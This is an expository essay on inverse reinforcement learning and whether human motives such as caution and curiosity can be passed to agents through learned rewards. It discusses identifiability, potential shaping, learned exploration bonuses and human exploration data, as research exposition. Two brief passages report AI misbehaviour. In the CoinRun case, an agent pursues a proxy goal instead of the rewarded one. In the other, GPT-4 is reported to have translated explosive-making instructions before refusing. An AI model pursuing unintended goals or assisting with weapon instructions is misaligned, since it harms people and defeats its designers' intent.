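# Can human motives such as safety and curiosity be passed to artificial agents through reward functions learned from demonstrations?

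## Motives, rewards and demonstrations: the question and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning is a machine learning method that takes a record of what someone did and searches for a scoring rule, or reward function, under which those actions would have been good choices. Engineers can then train an artificial agent to score highly on that rule. This is useful because people who do a task well often cannot write down what makes a performance good. The method might also allow human motives such as caution, curiosity and concern for others to be passed to machines without anyone first having to produce a theory of those motives.

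A driver may slow down on a wet road because she fears a crash, because she fears a fine for exceeding a lower speed limit that applies in the rain, or out of a habit her instructor drilled into her. In all three cases, a dashboard camera records the car slowing from 90 to 70 kilometres an hour when the rain starts. A machine that learns from the recording can certainly learn to slow down, but it is much less clear which of the three motives it learns, if any.

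### States, actions, rewards and demonstrations

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of courses at Stanford, set out the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical feedback. A state is a description of the situation at one moment: for the driver, her speed, the wetness of the road and the distance to the next car. An action is what she does next, such as braking. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. A reward function attaches a number to taking a given action in a given state. Training aims at a high total of these numbers over time, the return:

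$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. This matters for a motive like caution, because braking loses time now and prevents a crash later. With a low enough γ, an agent would speed through the rain even if its reward function put a large penalty on crashing.

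Someone has to supply the reward function, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving to show why that is hard. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights. They report that in practice engineers adjusted the function by hand until they got the behaviour they wanted. People teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating, which is much easier than specifying a reward function.

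A demonstration is a sequence of states and the actions someone took in them. The simplest way to use it is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to give the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state, without a reward function. This is often effective, but its best-known weakness is drift. A small error takes the agent into states for which it has few examples, where it makes further errors and drifts further. Gammelli and colleagues describe an algorithm called DAgger that corrects this. The agent acts, the expert labels the states it reached with the right actions, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. DAgger works as long as an expert is available to label each new kind of situation.

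Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes demonstrations and finds a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. That reward function can then be used to derive a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, saw two uses for this: acquiring a skill from an expert and, in science, finding out what a natural system such as an animal is optimising. They also pointed out that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, a difficulty that bears directly on whether motives can be passed to agents this way.

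### Why a reward might carry further than a copy

The case for the extra step is that an agent can pursue a reward in places the demonstrator never went. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must learn from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. Cloning teaches it to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never reached. With IRL, the robot might instead learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can look for those anywhere. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, one of the comparison programs copied the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert act, and chose at random everywhere else.

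A reward can also remain useful to a machine with a different body. Suppose a loaded lorry learns from the wet-road driver. It will brake too late if it copies the moment at which her small car brakes, but if it has learned a penalty for losing grip and knows how a lorry handles, it will calculate that it must brake earlier than she did. Abbeel and Ng say the whole field rests on the presupposition that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Two decades later, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) still describes IRL as resting on a similar assumption, that the expert has a reward function which would produce the desired behaviour if an agent planned with it in a new environment.

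Some writers want systems to do more than imitate people. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on AI alignment, distinguishes using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to imitate people, which at best matches human performance, from using it to learn what people care about, which could let a more capable system serve them better than they serve themselves. A system needs only the wet-road driver's habits to drive as well as she does, but to keep her safer than she keeps herself, it would need to know that she was trying to stay safe.

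A reward function learned from demonstrations may not work in situations they don't cover. *BC-IRL* (2023) reports that leading inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods of the time learned rewards that overfitted the demonstrations. In a simple task with four demonstrated paths, the learned reward was high only close to those paths and gave no useful direction to an agent that started elsewhere. The paper's own method adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations. In difficult new settings, its success rate was over twice that of the methods it was compared with. Learned rewards therefore differ in how well they generalize beyond the demonstrations, and the only way to know is to test them in new situations.

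### Motives and reward functions

A motive is a psychological fact about a person, namely what she is acting for. A reward function is a rule that produces a numerical training signal while an agent learns. DeepMind (2021) separates the designer's aim from the signal with a thought experiment. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind, such as balancing a pole, and turns it into a learning signal for Bob, the agent. Bob receives the signal but not the thought behind it. With inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), Alice can infer the signal from someone's behavior instead of writing it herself, but Bob still receives only the signal.

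Motives and rewards are easy to confuse. The wet-road driver receives no numerical reward when she brakes. She brakes because she wants to avoid the ditch or a fine, and a reward function that penalises speed on wet surfaces will fit her behaviour in either case. Villin (2024), in slides for a machine-learning conference, blurs this distinction by describing the goal of IRL as to "retrieve the rewards motivating the expert".

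Abbeel and Ng remark that the "true" reward in driving is perhaps "personal happiness", and that the difficulty is expressing happiness as a function of the states of the road. Their algorithm does not require anyone to specify that function. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a collision just now or being in the middle lane, and looks for a policy that accumulates about the same discounted total of each feature as the expert does. If every total matches, the two policies earn about the same return whatever the weights are, including the expert's own unknown weights. The agent is therefore guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even though the algorithm may never recover that standard. This is useful for producing a competent driver, but it does not ensure that a motive has been passed on, because the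 method can succeed without determining what the expert was after. The designer also chooses the features, and if none of them concerns police or speed limits, the result cannot explicitly include fear of a fine.

Researchers disagree about how far a reward function could stand in for a motive. Many accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it among three assumptions that the field should make explicit and reconsider. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward function, roughly one that depends only on the present situation and not on how the agent got there. For example, a driver who takes wet bends gently because she skidded an hour ago is responding to her history, and such a function can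 reflect that only if the designer has made the skid part of the state. The same paper shows that reward can express many tasks, so the result limits the hypothesis without making it useless.

A further sense of "reward" comes from neuroscience. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, an essay that compares brains with reinforcement learners, treats the brain as having its own reward function, made up of innate drives such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. If that is right, something like a reward signal helped form the driver's caution over the years. That signal still differs from her motive on a particular wet morning, which may concern a court summons, and no innate drive is specifically about those. An IRL algorithm trained on her driving may recover neither the reward signal nor the motive.

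### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Psychologists call a motivation intrinsic when a person does something for its own sake. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* gives exploring novel or surprising things as an example, and contrasts it with extrinsic motivation, which aims at outcomes such as food or avoiding pain. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, describes two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. Their homework may be identical. Both of the driver's fears are extrinsic in this sense, while a detour down an unfamiliar lane just to see where it goes would be intrinsically motivated.

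In machine learning, the same words describe the source of a numerical reward. An extrinsic reward comes from the task or the environment. An intrinsic reward, as *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* explains, is one that the agent's program can compute from its own experience, without knowing the task in advance, and designers use it alone or add it to a task reward. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes one version from earlier work, which rewards the agent in proportion to how much its predictions improve. An exploration bonus, an extra reward that makes an agent explore, is often intrinsic in this sense, but that does not imply that the agent finds anything interesting.

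The two usages can conflict. Suppose an algorithm infers a fixed reward function from the behavior of curious people. The people were intrinsically motivated, but the function is extrinsic by the machine-learning definition because it is a static rule that comes from outside the new agent. Curiosity about a lane usually fades once a person knows where the lane goes, and a static rule cannot reproduce this fading unless the state records what the agent has already found out.

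### Three grades of success

Whether a motive has "passed" to a machine can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The least demanding is *repetition*, in which the agent does what the person did in the same kind of situation. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a suitable check, which is to hold back some demonstrations during training and compare the agent's actions with them afterwards. If the agent slows about as much as the driver did on held-back recordings of the same rainy roads, it has achieved repetition. Behavioural cloning can pass this test.

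*Generalisation* requires the agent to behave as the person would in situations that the demonstrations did not cover. Testing it requires such a situation, such as an icy bridge, where the agent's behaviour can be compared with the driver's own conduct or at least her considered judgement. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a precise definition of a version of this. Two experts share one true reward function and act optimally in two different environments, and an algorithm finds a reward compatible with the behaviour of both. That reward generalises to a third environment if an agent trained on it there would be optimal under the true reward. A sufficient condition is that observing a third expert in the third environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. This is a weaker requirement than full identification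 of the reward, so an agent can generalise to many new environments while the question of its motive stays open, provided that none of those environments distinguishes between the candidate motives.

The most demanding grade is *shared reason*, in which the agent acts for the sake of the same outcome as the person. This need not involve any claim about feelings. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that observers can test. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

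The test for the wet-road driver is to guarantee that driving at full speed will bring no fine, no injury, or neither, and see whether she still slows down. She has to know about the guarantee because a person's reasons depend on what they believe.

| Why she slows | No fine possible | No injury possible | Neither possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of injury | still slows | speeds up | speeds up |
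| Fear of a fine | speeds up | still slows | speeds up |
| Both fears, each sufficient | still slows | still slows | speeds up |
| Habit | still slows | still slows | still slows |

An agent shares her reason, in this sense, if its behaviour follows the same row as hers. The "both fears" row shows why ruling out one outcome at a time is not enough. For mixed motives, Ward and colleagues fix several outcomes together and look for the smallest set that changes the choice. In their example, a woman gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough by itself. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but that outcome is not in any smallest set, so it does not count as a reason.

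In practice, an agent can reach one grade without reaching another. In the video game CoinRun, a coin lies at the right-hand end of each level by default. Researchers trained an agent on the game by reinforcement learning, and it learned to run to the end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, at least by itself, a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many positions did change course when the coin moved. No demonstrations were involved, so the case is not evidence about IRL as such, but it shows a risk at the last step of the route. Even with the right reward function, training can produce an agent that pursues something else that happened to coincide with the rewarded goal.

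The test has limits. Ward and colleagues prove that observed reactions reveal an agent's actual reasons if the agent responds optimally to every change in its surroundings and alters its behaviour only when that leaves it strictly better off. People don't meet these conditions, so a driver who fails to speed up when the fine disappears may have another motive or may just be slow to adjust. A guarantee can also change more than intended. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model had been translating in order to teach the user to make a bomb. More likely, the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

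Ordinary demonstrations seldom contain such guarantees. On most wet roads in a driver's log, a crash and a fine are both possible, and the drivers in all four rows of the table slow down on those roads.

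## Learning a motive to explore from demonstrations

An agent that has to find something out must try actions before it knows whether they will lead to reward. Engineers usually encourage this with an exploration bonus they design themselves. In *Show me the Way*, Hussenot, Dadashi and colleagues (2020) proposed learning the bonus from demonstrations instead. They argue that people explore out of curiosity, for fun or in competition, and hold back to stay safe. A bonus learned from behaviour might pass these motives on to an agent with, in their words, "little assumptions about their rationale". The learned bonus helped an agent in a small grid world, but it is harder to say whether it did so by passing on a motive.

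### Paying an agent for novelty

Some tasks defeat an agent that pursues only the task reward. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards are so rare that the agent may never find one to learn from. In *Pitfall!*, the steady losses that come from trying things can teach it to stop trying. The usual remedy is to pay the agent for novelty, and the simplest way to do that is to count:

$$B(s,a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

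Here N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The bonus is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth.

Counting fails when no two observations are exactly alike, as with camera images. Random network distillation (RND) avoids this problem by using two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers, and its prediction error is the bonus. The error shrinks for observations that resemble ones the second network has often trained on, so it roughly measures unfamiliarity. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) still includes RND among the representative curiosity methods in its comparison.

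Hussenot and colleagues object that all such bonuses push an agent towards visiting everything. Most realistic settings contain far too much to visit, and most of it is irrelevant to the task. They cite a study by Taïga and colleagues in which leading bonuses made agents worse at most Atari games. People, by contrast, draw on prior knowledge. In another experiment they cite, players struggled with a simple video game after researchers changed how its objects looked or rotated its gravity, although the underlying game was the same. People also don't always prefer newer things, since very unfamiliar ones can frighten them.

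A more recent result shows that a reward for novelty can lead an agent to pass up information entirely. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. Playing keeps the display producing random digits and colours but reveals nothing about the alarm. The researchers used a version of the count bonus that pays 1/√(N+1) for an observation seen N times before. They proved that every policy that maximises this bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection. Two rewards for surprising observations lead to the same choice, whatever the discount factor.

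A designer could respond with a better formula, such as one that rewards the agent for reducing uncertainty. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes this as closer to what drives people. Hussenot and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a formula at all.

### Why the bonus needs a memory

A person is trying several keys on a row of locked doors. She tries the first key on the first door, fails to open it, and puts the key back. The scene looks exactly as it did before, but she would be foolish to try that key on that door again. As with the driver's unfamiliar lane, a reward based only on the present state does not account for what she has already learned.

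Hussenot and colleagues therefore let the bonus depend on the history, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions so far:

$$h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t)$$

The agent then maximises R(s,a) + B(h,a), where the task reward R depends only on the current state and action, while the bonus B can also use the history h. Count bonuses and RND depend on history too, but their designers chose in advance how to summarise it, for example as a visit count. A learned bonus can in principle use whatever features of the history the demonstrator responded to.

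Mathematically, ordinary IRL applies if the entire history is treated as the state, but histories almost never repeat, so the algorithm has to generalise from every one it sees. Hussenot and colleagues thought theirs was among the first methods to recover a history-dependent reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) still describe most IRL methods as designed for rewards that don't depend on history. Their method infers a reward machine, a small automaton that changes its internal state as events occur and assigns rewards accordingly.

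### Working back from actions to a bonus

The method assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best available action for maximizing the sum of a task reward R, which the researchers know, and a bonus B, which they don't. The "little assumptions" therefore concern only what B represents, which could as easily be fear as fun. The demonstrator still has to plan perfectly for R + B. Hussenot and colleagues acknowledge that a person doing a task is not necessarily solving this kind of problem.

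Cloning the demonstrator's behavior would have been easier, but the researchers decided against using it alone. Cloned policies drift, and they expected this to be worse for a policy that depends on the whole history. They also wanted something that would carry over to new environments and possibly new tasks. Cloning is still the first step of their algorithm. They train an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory, to predict the demonstrator's next action from the history. The network outputs a score for each possible action, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher predicted probability.

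The second step reinterprets these scores. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, just as the clone picks the action with the highest logit. Hussenot and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q-values for some unknown reward. Q-values obey the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the value of what follows:

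$$Q(h,a) = R(s,a) + B(h,a) + \gamma\, Q(h',a')$$

Here h' is the history one step later and a' is the action the clone ranks highest at that point. (If chance affects what happens next, the last term is an average.) Only B is unknown, so the equation can be turned round:

$$B_{\text{target}} = Q(h,a) - \gamma\, Q(h',a') - R(s,a)$$

Suppose the demonstrator takes a step that loses one point, so R = −1. The clone gives that step a logit of 5, the best logit at the next step is 4, and γ is 0.99. The target is 5 − 0.99 × 4 − (−1) = 2.04. The method treats this 2.04 as a hidden benefit that explains why the demonstrator took the step despite losing a point. A second LSTM then learns to output such targets for every step in the demonstrations, and this network is the bonus.

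That leaves the actions the demonstrator never took. The equation gives no target for them, because the recordings don't show what would have happened next. Hussenot and colleagues fill the gap with what they call a heuristic. For each recorded step, the algorithm draws one of the other actions at random and trains the bonus network to give it a fixed low value, B_min, which could be the lowest target anywhere in the data. The full training loss for a step is

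$$L = \big(B_{\text{target}} - B(h,a)\big)^2 + \big(B_{\min} - B(h,\tilde a)\big)^2$$

where ã is the randomly drawn action. The first term comes from the theory of optimal choice. The second amounts to a rule that whatever the demonstrator didn't do was bad, and it matters a great deal for how to read the experiments.

The method's guarantee comes from earlier work by Klein and colleagues. Under the learned reward, the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy by at most a constant times (ε₁ + ε₂)/(1 − γ), where ε₁ is the clone's error in predicting actions and ε₂ is the second network's error in fitting the targets. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the errors by 100, so both networks have to be accurate. A learned reward of zero everywhere would also satisfy the guarantee, since every policy would then be optimal. Hussenot and colleagues reply that this is unlikely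 because an accurate clone must score the demonstrated action above the rest. Their reply is fair, but a reward just for imitating the demonstrator would satisfy the guarantee as well.

The size of the bonus is also partly arbitrary. If the clone's logits for all actions in the first situation were 3 points higher, its predicted probabilities would be the same, but the target in the example would rise from 2.04 to 5.04. Researchers who later interpreted language models' logits in the same way faced the same problem. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that the log-probability a fine-tuned model gives to each word fragment equals a reward plus a similar shifting term. This term is a form of potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing the best policy. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a related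 method for extracting a reward from a language model assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations. Hussenot and colleagues make much the same assumption about their explorer.

### Keys and doors

KeysDoors is a grid world built to test the method. The version used has five rows and five columns, with one key and one door at random positions in each column. One key opens one door, and the agent can find out which only by trial and error. It can move in four directions, take, open or wait. Using "take" or "open" makes it lose any key it is carrying. The agent loses one point for every action except waiting, and earns 100 for opening the right door with the right key. An agent that never finds the right pair soon learns that waiting is best.

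The demonstrator was a program that tried the leftmost key on each door from left to right, then the second key, and so on until a door opened. After that it went straight to the correct key and door five times in a row. The researchers trained the bonus on 200 random layouts with 10 demonstrations each, using only images of the grid.

They then wrote seven variations on this program and ran all eight behaviours in 20 layouts not used to train the bonus network. For each run they computed the learned bonus, a count bonus and RND. They counted a bonus as favouring one behaviour over another if its values were higher overall along the first. They preferred this to training an agent and looking at its score, because a score wouldn't show which of the demonstrator's habits the bonus reflected.

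| Behaviour, compared with the original program | Learned bonus | Count bonus | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Tries the pairs in reverse order | Lower | Similar | Similar |
| Tries the pairs in random order | Lower | Similar | Similar |
| Drops the key on the way to the door | Lower | Similar | Similar |
| Stands still | Much lower | Close to zero | Negative, but no lower on average |
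| Waits on about a tenth of its steps | Lower | Similar | Similar |
| "Unsafe": uses "take" at every move until it has a key | Lower | Similar | Similar |

RND did surprisingly badly, giving random actions a higher bonus than systematic search. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that this is because the program has to keep returning to the same key to try it on each door, and familiar places earn little bonus. This supports their criticism of novelty, since careful search often means going back.

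In the test where the agent drops its key, it still walks to the door by the same route as before, but the learned bonus fell. The researchers interpreted a cluster of low values as the bonus given after the loss. In this test, the bonus seems to respond to what the agent is carrying as well as where it is going.

Finally, the researchers trained agents on the bonus in 10 new layouts, with two runs in each. The agents used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error, and took a random action 10% of the time. Agents without a bonus quickly got stuck waiting. Agents with the learned bonus solved all 10 layouts, much faster than agents with a count bonus, even though the count bonus used the grid's exact state and the learned bonus used images. The researchers tried four learning rates for each method and reported the best.

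The researchers divided the learned bonus by √k, where k is the number of training steps so far, so that the agents would not keep exploring forever. After 10,000 steps, the bonus is a hundredth of its original size. Some fading is a sensible precaution. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus can keep an agent exploring what it already understands and pull its final policy away from the best one. However, losing interest once there is nothing left to find out is a large part of curiosity. The demonstrations contained such a shift, since the program stopped searching once it had found the right pair, and the bonus took the history as an input. But in the one test where an agent learned from the bonus, the researchers still added the fading by hand.

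### Safety, style or unfamiliarity

Hussenot and colleagues conclude that their bonus recovers biases and constraints in the demonstrations and transfers them to new environments. The evidence supports this for new layouts of the same grid, so the bonus does more than reproduce the demonstrations. It is unclear whether a policy cloned from the demonstrations would have done as well, because the training comparison didn't include one. That comparison matters because the argument for learning a reward is that it generalizes better than a cloned policy.

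The larger claim, that the bonus transfers *motives*, is doubtful because the demonstrator was a program that looped over keys and doors and had no motives. Using a program was helpful because the researchers knew exactly which regularities were in the data and could check for each one. But "safety" in this experiment only means not using "take" away from a key, and an agent that does use it there doesn't break or hurt anything in the grid. The "unsafe" program stops as soon as it has a key, so it loses nothing by a needless "take" except the one point deducted for any move.

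The reversed order is the most informative row in the table. Searching from left to right is no better than searching from right to left, because the correct pair is equally likely to be anywhere. A person who cared about finding the key, or about not breaking anything, would have no reason to prefer either order, but the bonus was still higher for the demonstrated one. Hussenot and colleagues count this as a success at capturing style, and for some purposes it is. But it also shows that the method could not distinguish the purpose of the search from an incidental detail of how someone programmed it.

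B_min offers a simple explanation for the whole column. The demonstrator program never waited, never used "take" away from a key and never began with the rightmost key. In training, these were all actions that the demonstrator did not take at that moment, and the algorithm pushed a random selection of such actions towards the same low value. The experimenters then called the three results a time constraint, a safety constraint and a style. The dropped key also fits, since the program never went to open a door empty-handed. A bonus that measured only resemblance to the demonstrations would produce the same pattern.

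A better test of safety would need two actions missing from the demonstrations, one harmful and one harmless, and some sign in the environment of which was which. A bonus that reflected a concern for safety should be lower for the harmful action. The closest case is KeysDoors, where waiting and the stray "take" both received a lower bonus.

A further problem is that part of what the algorithm recovers as intrinsic motivation may be the ordinary behaviour of someone who wants the prize and doesn't know where it is. The method assumes that anyone who knows the current state knows enough to do the task optimally, so it attributes all searching to the hidden bonus. But the demonstrator in KeysDoors doesn't know which key opens which door, and would have to try the keys even with no curiosity and no interest in anything but the 100 points.

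The bonus does carry over a tendency to accept a penalty for steps that bring no immediate reward. That was enough to stop the agents from getting stuck waiting, and no one had to write a formula for the bonus.

### When the explorers are people

Hussenot and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the grid simple and write that a larger test would need recordings of people exploring, which are costly to collect. Few such datasets existed, and none fitted their setting well. Hussenot's doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning: transferring human motivations to artificial agents* (2022), presents the method again with the same grid and scripted demonstrator. It describes the method as an indirect way of conveying what people know, because an agent must absorb the bonus slowly through its own experience.

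The thesis then applies a different method to human data. An algorithm learns a short list of plausible actions for each situation from recordings of people operating simulated robots, including some in which they were just playing around, and the agent chooses from the list. This worked well on difficult manipulation tasks. The method limits the agent's actions but doesn't infer what the person wanted, so it passes on skills without a learned motive. Hussenot also describes human data as harder to learn from than synthetic data, partly because the same person may act differently in the same situation, so the KeysDoors results may not hold for people.

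Other researchers combined demonstrations with curiosity, but designed the curiosity reward themselves instead of learning it from the demonstrations. *Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity* (Chen and Xu, 2020) adds two terms to the task reward, one for resembling a single demonstrated path and the other a standard prediction-error bonus for reaching states whose outcome the agent predicts badly.

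Recordings of human exploration had begun to appear by then. *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation* (2019) describes an agent that first imitated 693 paths people had taken through virtual houses while answering questions about the houses, and then trained further by reinforcement learning. In *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) gathered 80,000 demonstrations by paying online workers to steer a virtual robot through unfamiliar houses in search of objects such as a chair or a plant.

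Agents cloned from 70,000 of these demonstrations found the object in 35.4% of trials, slightly more often than the best agent trained by reinforcement learning (34.6%) but far less often than people (93.7%). They also picked up human-like ways of searching. On the researchers' measure of peeking into rooms, the clones scored 19.6%, people 13.8% and the reinforcement learner 9.7%. The clones sometimes turned on the spot to look around, which the reinforcement learner never did. Designers would have found it tedious to write rewards for all these habits, so in that respect the results support what Hussenot and colleagues had hoped. But the habits came from plain behavioural cloning, using a network with memory and no learned reward.

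A follow-up study, *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023), allows a comparison between human exploration and exploration driven almost purely by novelty. It trained agents to imitate three kinds of demonstration, with about 12 million steps of each. One set came from people. Another came from a program that covered as much new ground as possible until the object was in view. The third consisted of shortest paths, computed with a map that the agent would not have.

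| Source of demonstrations | Success after cloning | Success after further training from an equal start |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.1% | 66.1% |
| Program that seeks new ground | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Shortest paths | 6.4% | 43.6% |

For the last column, the researchers picked clones with the same success rate in the training houses, about 48%, and trained them further with a reward only for finding the object. The agents that had started from human search did best in new houses. More demonstrations from the ground-covering program did not let its clones catch up, because performance levelled off at around 70,000 demonstrations. People evidently do something more useful than visiting every new place, as Hussenot and colleagues argued. They were also right to worry about the effort of collecting human demonstrations, which took about 2,400 hours here.

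No published study seems to have recovered a history-dependent bonus from people's exploration and then trained a new agent on it. The object-search data would be imperfect for this, because the workers explored to find a plant and get paid. Much of their advantage may also have come from knowing where things are usually kept. Someone who skips the bathroom when looking for a microwave may be no more curious than a program that looks in every room.

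## Why the same behaviour fits many motives

Even if a demonstrator never makes a mistake, her behaviour leaves her motives uncertain. Suppose the wet-road driver has a reward function, knows the probability of each outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected return. Many reward functions will still fit everything she does.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that fit a given behaviour. A reward function fits if it satisfies a set of inequalities, which require the demonstrated action in every state to lead to at least as much discounted reward as any alternative. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every action is optimal when none earns anything. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that further observation therefore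 never rules it out.

The zero reward is easy to recognise and discard. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes a less obvious case, a reward function that rewards each demonstrated action and nothing else. It fits perfectly but contains only a list of what the driver did. Algorithms therefore need a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell's rule favours rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the next best by a wide margin, with a penalty on large rewards. Such rules, which Amin and Singh call heuristics, pick one candidate but give no reason to think it is the driver's own.

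### Changes that never matter

Some differences between reward functions have no effect on behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described the most important kind, now known as potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

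Here s' is the state that follows. Suppose the driver crosses a bridge on her way home, and the potential is 10 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, driving onto the bridge earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9, and driving off it costs 10. The cost comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the two cancel. The same thing happens at every state along a route, which leaves only the two ends:

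$$G' = G + \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The middle term shrinks to zero on an endless journey, and it is zero on a journey that ends because the final state has a potential of zero by convention. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where she starts. Every policy gains or loses this same amount, so the same policy is still best.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of change may make a worse policy rank highest, unless one assumes more about the environment.

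A driver who enjoys reaching the bridge and is equally sorry to leave it will therefore drive exactly like one who doesn't care about bridges. Their motives differ, but this is harmless when training an agent, as long as the discount factor stays the same. If an agent with γ = 0.5 inherits the same rewards, it gains 9 for driving onto the bridge and loses only 5 for leaving, so it has a reason to detour over the bridge.

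### Two fears with the same score

The driver's two fears lead to different behaviour where there is no camera. Suppose that driving at full speed in the rain saves her time worth 1 unit but carries a 2% risk of injury and, where there is a camera, a 20% chance of a fine. If she fears only injury and counts it as a loss of 100, her expected loss is 2% × 100 = 2. If she fears only fines and counts one as a loss of 10, her expected loss is 20% × 10 = 2 where there is a camera and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the net value of full speed to her, compared with 0 for slowing down.

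| Road | She fears only injury | She fears only a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Injury risk and camera | 1 − 2 = −1, so she slows | 1 − 2 = −1, so she slows |
| Injury risk, no camera | 1 − 2 = −1, so she slows | 1 − 0 = 1, so she speeds |

On the road with a camera, fear of a crash and fear of a fine lead to the same choice and the same score. Recordings from that road could not show which fear the driver had, even if she sometimes chose the worse action, with a frequency that depended on how much she stood to lose. Replacing one fear with the other is an example of what Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call S'-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the average the same. Here, it moves the loss from the crash to the fine.

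Whether the ambiguity does harm depends on how the reward will be used. According to Skalse and colleagues, a source of data is good enough for a use if any two rewards that would have produced the same data also give the same result in that use. An agent that only drives past working cameras can learn either fear, because both will make it slow down. The ambiguity becomes a problem if a camera is removed, because the two fears can then lead to different behaviour.

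Many practical uses don't require knowing people's motives. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved its measure of route quality by 16–24%. If people avoid a steep road, a route planner can avoid it too without knowing whether they dislike the effort or the danger.

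Economists often want to predict how people would behave under a policy that has not been tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and it has varied little over the years, so past behaviour could not directly show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust report that researchers estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the alternatives. Because many different preferences could explain behaviour under a single tax regime, such predictions also depend on the researchers' assumptions about the form of those preferences.

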